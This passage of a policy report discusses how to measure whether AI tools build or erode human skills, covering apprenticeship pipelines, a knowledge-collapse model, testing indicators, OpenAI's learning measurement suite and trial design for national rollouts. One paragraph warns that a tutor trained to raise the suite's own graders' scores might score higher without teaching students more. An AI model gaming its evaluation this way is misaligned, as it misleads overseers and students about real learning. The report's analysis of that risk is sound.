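Both models assume that people learn mainly by doing the tasks that AI takes over, or by being near an expert while they do them. They also assume that no one who benefits later pays for the training now. Universities, professional bodies or governments could pay, as governments already do for doctors in many countries.

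A cut in trainee hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. A profession with 30,000 experts who each work for 30 years after five years of training needs 1,000 new experts a year to stay the same size. If employers cut their intake of trainees by 20%, nothing changes for five years, because earlier trainees are still finishing. Ten years after the cut there are 29,000 experts, a fall of only 3%. After 35 years there are 24,000. That may be enough if AI lets each expert do 25% more work (24,000 × 1.25 = 30,000), but few professions would know whether it will in time to adjust their intake.

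Headcounts of experts are therefore the wrong place to look for early evidence. Three kinds of data would count against the models sooner:

- Employers that automate the most junior work keep training as many beginners as similar employers that automate less.
- Beginners who start with AI reach a given standard, on a test without it, as fast as earlier beginners did.
- People who trained without the junior tasks do as well in senior jobs as people who did them.

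The evidence so far is mixed. The American support agents learned fast with AI and seemed to keep some of their gains when it crashed, which contradicts the assumption that help from AI prevents learning. The patent-lawyer trial supports that assumption, since only the senior lawyers' unaided work improved.

### If people stop adding to shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model a different loss. Good decisions in their model need both general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease usually develops, and knowledge of the particular case. Someone who works out a problem learns about the case and, as a by-product, adds a little to what everybody knows. For example, a programmer who spends an evening fixing an error and posts the solution online helps many strangers, none of whom paid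 for it.

A programmer who gets accurate advice from an AI about a specific problem doesn't need to spend an evening solving it. The programmer is sensible to use the AI, and the program works sooner, but nobody posts the solution. Because each person ignores this small loss to others, people as a group put too little effort into working out solutions themselves.

Suppose a field has 1,000 units of shared knowledge, 10% of which goes out of date each year, and people add 100 units a year, so the stock is stable. If AI halves what people add, the stock drifts down towards 500, where losses again equal additions. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it can fall much further, because people get less out of their own effort when there is less shared knowledge to build on, and so add even less. If AI advice in the model is accurate beyond a certain point and people readily cut back their effort,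 shared knowledge eventually vanishes. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though it improves every decision today.

The conclusion depends on general knowledge coming from human effort. If AI discovers things that people can check and use, that knowledge has another source, and the collapse need not happen. The model also assumes that people make less effort when AI gives them good answers, but researchers, hobbyists and people who enjoy arguing online may keep contributing for other reasons. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely, so a forum where people could easily post what they had worked out with AI would help.

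To test the model, researchers could compare fields or language communities that took up AI at different times and count what people add to public forums, open software and reference works. Fewer posts alone wouldn't prove much, because most questions on a programming forum have been asked before, and an AI can answer those with no loss to anyone. A better measure is the number of new problems for which people publish solutions. If that number didn't fall in the fields that use AI most, or if advice in those fields stayed accurate as human contributions fell, the model would be wrong about them.

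## What governments and AI companies could track

Measuring what people can do without AI means testing them, waiting, and testing them again, which takes more work than counting the solutions programmers post on a public forum. Schools already hold exam marks, tax offices hold job records and AI companies hold users' conversations, but hardly anyone has linked these records.

### Seven indicators

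| Indicator | What it measures | Who could collect it | How often | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted test on a random sample | What people can do alone | Exam board or statistics office | Yearly | Good work done with AI looks like skill |
| Assisted and unassisted scores side by side | How much the tool adds today | The same body, in the same session | Yearly | A better AI model looks like better or worse users |
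| Delayed and transfer tests | Whether learning lasts and carries over to new problems | Schools and researchers | Weeks and months after AI use | Remembering an AI's answer looks like learning |
| Persistence | How long people keep trying alone | Whoever runs the unassisted test | Yearly | Giving up looks like inability |
| Catching AI errors | Whether people notice a wrong answer | Exam boards, employers, AI companies | Yearly | Trust in AI looks like judgement |
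| Entry-level hiring and training | Whether beginners still get jobs that build skill | Tax and statistics offices | Monthly for hiring, yearly for training | Steady total employment looks like open doors |
| Comparison group with delayed access | What would have happened without the programme | The ministry that hands out accounts | At each stage of a rollout | Any change over time looks like an effect of AI |

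Schools can supply scores for work done without AI almost free, because most already hold supervised exams on paper. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* used only scores from before any grading on a curve. A teacher who grades on a curve gives the same share of top grades whatever the class has learned, so the grades would not show a loss that affected everyone. Exams also change every year, so a fall in the average could just mean harder questions. To follow a trend, an exam board has to keep some questions secret and reuse them. Adults don't sit such exams, so a statistics office would have to test a random sample of them.

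The gap between assisted and unassisted scores widens when people lose skill, but it also widens when a better model comes out, so the exam board should always publish both scores. Trattner recommends randomly choosing which questions each person answers with AI, because the two halves of the test may not be equally hard.

Trattner suggests giving the delayed test after 7 to 14 days, and adding later tests for tools that people use for years. Some questions should also be closer than others to what people practised. If someone practised checking health claims, the nearest question would be about another health claim that rests on the same kind of evidence. A more distant question would be about a health claim that needs a different kind of evidence, and the most distant would be about a political claim that the same method would settle. A person who can answer only the near questions may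 have learned facts about health but not a method for checking claims.

To measure persistence, the examiner needs hard but solvable problems and a computer that records how long each person works on a problem before skipping it. Offering a random half of participants a small reward for correct answers would help explain a poor result. If the reward raises AI users' scores to match those of people who had no AI, the users probably still have the skill but have become less willing to use it.

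An overall score is a poor measure of the ability to catch errors. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of questions. A woman who accepts every answer scores 90%. A man who corrects half of the wrong answers, but also changes 5% of the right ones, scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%. Their scores are almost the same, though only he catches any errors. Trattner's solution is to choose which answers will be wrong without regard to question difficulty, and to report people's responses to right and wrong answers separately.

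Tax records show how many beginners employers take on, but not whether the beginners learn anything. A government would also have to ask employers how many trainees they have and how long a trainee needs to reach a set standard without AI.

### What existing surveys can contribute

PISA comes closest to an unassisted test on a random sample. Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, compared it to an opinion poll because the pupils who take it represent about 33 million 15-year-olds. PISA also offers a rough measure of persistence, the share of "hasty" readers who rush through a text and give a quick wrong answer. That share has nearly doubled since 2018. Those years also included a pandemic and rising social media use, so the increase is a reason to measure persistence properly but is not evidence about AI.

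PISA's main weakness for this purpose is that each round tests different pupils, three or four years apart. The 2025 round added a test of learning and solving problems in the digital world. In early results, 64% of pupils reached the proficient level in computational problem solving, and the OECD will publish the rest in May 2027. The OECD plans to add a test of media and AI literacy in the 2029 round, which could show how well pupils judge what an AI tells them. That would cover the error-catching indicator for one age group, but the results won't be available before 2030.

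The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests the literacy, numeracy and problem solving of people aged 16 to 65 in their homes. Its two rounds were about a decade apart, and if that interval holds, the next will come in the early 2030s. Interviewers did most of the latest round in late 2022 and early 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. A government could treat that round as a baseline from just before mass AI use and give a similar test to a smaller sample every two years.

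Labour-force surveys are much more frequent. Every month or quarter, statistics offices ask a random sample of households who works, in what occupation and for how many hours. Official survey questions about AI mostly record use. For example, the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) cites a finding by the EU's statistics office that four in ten people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI for formal education in 2025. These questions would be more useful if interviewers also asked which tasks people still do without AI.

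In a small country, a labour-force survey also reaches too few beginners. If 5,000 employees answer and the proportions match those in the American payroll data, at most about 285 will be aged 22 to 25 and in jobs highly exposed to AI. Chance differences between two yearly samples could hide a fall of about 16% in that group. Tax records avoid this problem because they cover every employee.

The firmest recent commitments to measure AI's effect on skill are trials in schools. Estonia's AI Leap has one under way, and England will have three more in spring and summer 2027. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* invited state secondary schools to join them in November 2026:

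- Up to 51 schools will test Gemini's Guided Learning mode for mathematics homework over six weeks, against the usual homework support.
- Up to 63 schools will compare science revision with a guided assistant, with an ordinary assistant and without AI. Pupils will take an unaided test one to two weeks later.
- Up to 20 schools will teach biology with and without AI tools, test pupils about three weeks later, and examine how well they judge when to hand a task to AI.

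The science trial is the most useful for policy because it can separate the effect of guidance from the effect of AI. But all three are short, and none will show how years of use affect pupils or provide any evidence about adults.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI announced its own system, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, in March 2026. It built the suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite has five components, and the examples here use a hypothetical student revising photosynthesis.

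| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the AI model behaves, through orders in ordinary language | The model asks what she already knows before it explains |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations without names attached, and label features such as engagement and error correction | A label marks the point where she drops the idea that plants get their mass from soil |
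| Learning quality graders | Score each moment on whether she reached her goal and whether the model taught well | The exchange scores higher if the model gave hints and she then explained the process |
| Longitudinal learning graders | Follow the same student's conversations over time | By spring she attempts a question before asking for help |
| Standardized measures | Give established tests from outside OpenAI, through ChatGPT, before, during and after access | She takes a critical-thinking test in January and again in June |

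OpenAI has a sound reason for building a way to track students' motivation, engagement, persistence, planning and recall together. A single exam can show that a student remembers more while missing that she has become less motivated or gives up sooner. Few school systems track all five.

Most of the suite still measures assisted work. The system instructions change the tutor and measure nothing, while the classifiers and both kinds of grader assess what a student does in conversation with the AI. A student who takes one hint and finishes the problem on paper may look the same there as one who gave up after the hint. Only the standardized tests can measure unassisted skill, and only if ChatGPT gives no help during them and the student has no other assistant open. The suite can also include schools' exam scores "where available", but these should be required for measuring dependence.

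Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* argues that a company raises questions about both the measure and its motive when it has to invent a new measure to show that its product works. The timing gives this objection some force, because OpenAI introduced the suite and complained that ordinary test scores are too narrow in the same announcement as a trial in which scores had clearly improved on only one of two exams. But OpenAI did report the disappointing exam result, two universities helped design the suite, and the standardized tests come from third parties.

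A bigger risk is that OpenAI also wants to use the suite's results to improve its models. If it trains a tutor to raise the graders' scores, the tutor's conversations may score higher without teaching students more. Scores would then rise each year, and only a test that OpenAI doesn't control could show whether students had learned more.

OpenAI is validating the suite in the Estonian trial and intends to release it publicly. To validate it properly, the researchers would need to show that its scores predict an outcome measured independently of the suite. They could pair students who had the same marks before AI Leap but very different suite scores, then check whether the higher scorer does better on a later supervised exam. If the suite scores don't improve on predictions from the earlier marks alone, the classifiers and graders are measuring a style of conversation.

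### Linking conversations to tests

Fan's proposal uses the same records but focuses on independent tests. Researchers would recruit students who already use a general assistant for ordinary coursework and agree to share their conversations. Software would label each turn by topic and by who did each part of the thinking. The students would take a test before the study, then tests without AI on the same topics. Some of these would come immediately, some after a delay, and some would use new kinds of problem.

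Comparing AI use with scores by topic matters because a student may have AI write her history essays but work through her algebra herself. If she later does worse in history than her earlier scores would predict, but no worse in algebra, that difference reveals more about the effect of delegating work than her average mark does.

Labelling topics is already feasible. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used software to label 250,000 conversations with Claude. The software judged that the user was trying to learn something in 70% of them, and recorded what the user wanted to learn and how Claude taught it. Labelling who did the thinking is harder. In one of Fan's pilots, software sorted job tasks by the kind of thinking they required, based only on the main verb in each task's description. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two people reading the full descriptions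 agreed with each other at 0.80 but with the software at only 0.49. Fan therefore wants people to check the labels before anyone uses them.

A second pilot failed for a different reason. Fan analysed existing data on 181 university students whose conversations and grades were on record. They did much better on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, and there were too few students to compare different kinds of user.

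The new study would need thousands of students, because Fan plans for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD. Trials have found effects of around 0.4 SD, but varied use of AI in ordinary courses and labelling errors both shrink the difference. Even in a study that large, students would choose how to use AI, so Fan adds a randomized part. The assistant would give one group answers, another hints, another feedback on their attempts, and another an evaluation of those attempts. Fan would also include students with different levels of expertise, since hints alone can overwhelm a beginner.

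Fan's safeguards are part of the design:

- Students can opt out without any academic penalty.
- A research unit holds the data, and teachers and disciplinary staff have no control over it.
- The unit keeps data for a limited time and lets others audit the labels.
- Nobody uses a label for an important decision about an individual.
- Researchers check whether the labels are wrong more often for multilingual students and students with disabilities.

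Fan concedes that the proposal was written without students, teachers or assessment specialists, and thinks they should help design any real version.

### Privacy against linkage

The safeguards create a problem, because the students who copy most have the strongest reason to refuse to take part. If 60% of students agree but only 30% of heavy copiers do, the study will understate how common copying is, and possibly how harmful. Schools can check for this without reading any conversations, by comparing the average exam marks of students who agreed and students who refused.

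Linking the data also makes a leak more damaging. A leaked conversation log may be embarrassing, but one joined to a name, a school and an exam mark is much worse. The outside assessors of AI Leap warned of data breaches and said that schools may lack the means to meet their legal duties. In a better arrangement, the AI company would send a statistics office a short summary for each consenting student, such as the share of turns in which the student wrote the first draft, labelled with a code. The exam board would send marks under the same code, and the office would join the two without letting researchers see names or conversations.

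Sharing only the company's summaries of conversations protects students, but nobody outside the company can check those summaries, so some students would have to donate full conversations for an audit. Removing names is also weak protection in a small country, because a school may have only one eleventh-grader who takes both Russian and physics.

Governments have to settle the law first. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, Estonian students got their app months after their teachers got AI accounts, partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until an amendment in December 2025. In May 2026, Greece required schools to assess the effect on privacy before adopting AI and barred them from profiling students. A study that labels each student by how much work they delegate to AI might count as profiling there, unless the law exempts research.

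### Who checks the supplier

Those Greek rules appear in OpenAI's November report on education in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, summarises the report. In it, OpenAI writes that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. This is good advice, and a government can write it into its contract with OpenAI. The contract should give evaluators the usage data they need and the right to publish without approval.

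Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an app builds skill. According to the same post, the 182 students who rated Estonia's learning app gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and far more of them would discourage others from using it than recommend it. Students may dislike the app because it teaches them by making them do the thinking, or it may simply be a bad app, and only a test of their learning can show which.

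Independence also means publishing unfavourable results. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) commits Accelerate, an American organisation, to summarising every evaluation it commissioned in the 2025–26 school year, whether the results are encouraging, disappointing or inconclusive. Governments can make the same commitment before they see any data. Full independence is harder because evaluators who want conversation logs must get them from the company. That is another reason to give the main test on paper, without the company's involvement.

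### Making some people wait

A comparison group has to go without access for a while, and people object to this as unfair. AI Leap avoided the objection among upper secondary schools by including all of them at once. Vocational schools had to wait, and Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, told Õpetajate Leht with a smile that their heads had been downright cross with him. A minister who deliberately leaves out half the schools can expect stronger objections.

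Trials so far range from clear losses to clear gains, so the pupils who wait for an AI tool may end up better off. The objection to making them wait would be decisive if the tool were known to help. Giving an untested tool to everyone is also an experiment on them, but without a control group. Most programmes make people wait anyway. OpenAI says that national rollouts typically happen in phases, with teachers first and small pilots for school students. Choosing the order by lottery adds no delay for the average school and stops the best-connected schools from going first.

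To make the wait fairer, the ministry should set a fixed end date, exempt pupils from it who need the tool because of a disability, and stop early if the results become clear. It should also train teachers in all schools at the start, which would help the waiting schools and isolate the effect of giving pupils access. Pupils in the waiting schools will still use free assistants at home, so the comparison measures only the effect of the official programme.

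### Models that change and the cost

A two-year study will probably last longer than the model it started with. It makes more sense to let the model change and keep the test the same, because freezing the model would produce precise results about a product that nobody uses any more. Trattner advises researchers to archive model versions, instructions and outputs where they can, so they can later connect a change in scores to a change in the tool.

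Short trials within a long study would also help. Each September, a school system could randomly assign a few classes to the newest model and others to the previous one. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that OpenAI plans a similar mix of long causal studies and quicker ones in its Learning Lab, a research network meant to continue across model releases. OpenAI will also use the lab's findings to inform its products.

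Testing costs little compared with providing access. AI Leap's pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the state and half from private partners, for about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, or roughly €160 per person. If testing one person for an hour cost €50, 6,000 tests would cost €300,000, or 7.5% of that budget. Linking conversations to marks would cost more because it needs lawyers, secure computers and people to check the labels, so a government with little money should start with the tests.

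### A minimal plan for a small country

Suppose a country with 100 secondary schools wants to give every pupil an official AI assistant. It could do the following.

1. Before the launch, the exam board picks 20 pupils at random in each school and gives these 2,000 pupils a one-hour test on paper.
2. The ministry trains all the teachers and then holds a public draw. Fifty schools start in September and the other fifty a year later.
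3. In June, the board tests the same pupils again without AI. Most questions cover topics from the autumn, which builds in a delay, and some are of a kind that nobody has practised. A short final part offers an assistant that is sometimes wrong.
4. Every year, the statistics office gives 2,000 randomly chosen adults a one-hour test without AI.
5. The tax office counts, every month and by occupation, how many people under 26 start a job.

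That is 6,000 tests in the first year. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between schools and the first test predicts the second well, the school comparison can detect an effect of about 0.15 SD. The adult test could detect a year-to-year change of about 0.06 SD in the national average. Because it has no control group, it could show a decline in adults' skills but not whether AI caused it. If the country also gives adults free subscriptions, it could randomize their start dates in the same way.

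### Deciding in advance what the results mean

The government should publish how it will interpret each possible result before the first test, or every side will find support for its own view in the results. Trattner advises deciding in advance how large a difference has to be to matter. If the country chooses 0.1 standard deviations, it could commit to these interpretations of the June test.

| Reading | Unassisted score in schools that started early, compared with schools that waited | What would strengthen it |
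|---|---|---|
| Skill | The whole 95% range lies above +0.1 SD | The gain also appears on unpractised kinds of question |
| Dependence | The whole range lies below −0.1 SD, on skills that pupils need when AI is missing or wrong | Pupils also skip more problems or accept more wrong answers |
| Neither | The whole range lies between −0.1 and +0.1 SD | Persistence and error-catching are also unchanged |
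| Unresolved | The range crosses +0.1 or −0.1 SD | – |

A clear fall in persistence would also count as dependence, even if unassisted scores did not fall. Much higher scores with AI would show only that the tool is useful, not that people had gained skill or become dependent. If employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI while unassisted scores stayed the same, that would suggest AI was replacing young workers.

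With 100 schools, the margin of error is about 0.1 SD either way. An estimated gain of 0.25 SD would count as skill. An estimated loss of 0.05 SD would be unresolved, because the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.05. The plan could never produce a result of "neither", because the range around any estimate is slightly wider than the band that counts as "neither". To have a good chance of showing that the programme makes no difference, the country would need about three times as much information. Several small countries could get it by running the same test and pooling their results.

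An average can also hide a gain for strong pupils and a loss for weak ones, so the government should decide beforehand which few groups it will examine separately. Fan thinks mixed results of this kind are the most likely outcome. For the linked records, Fan would accept evidence of harm only if students who delegate more show larger losses, the pattern holds at several sites and after allowing for differences between students, and a randomized comparison shows the same result. If the June test suggests dependence, the board should have the same pupils practise for a few weeks without AI and then test them again. If the loss disappears, pupils would need regular practice, but if it remains, the board would have reason to reconsider the programme.
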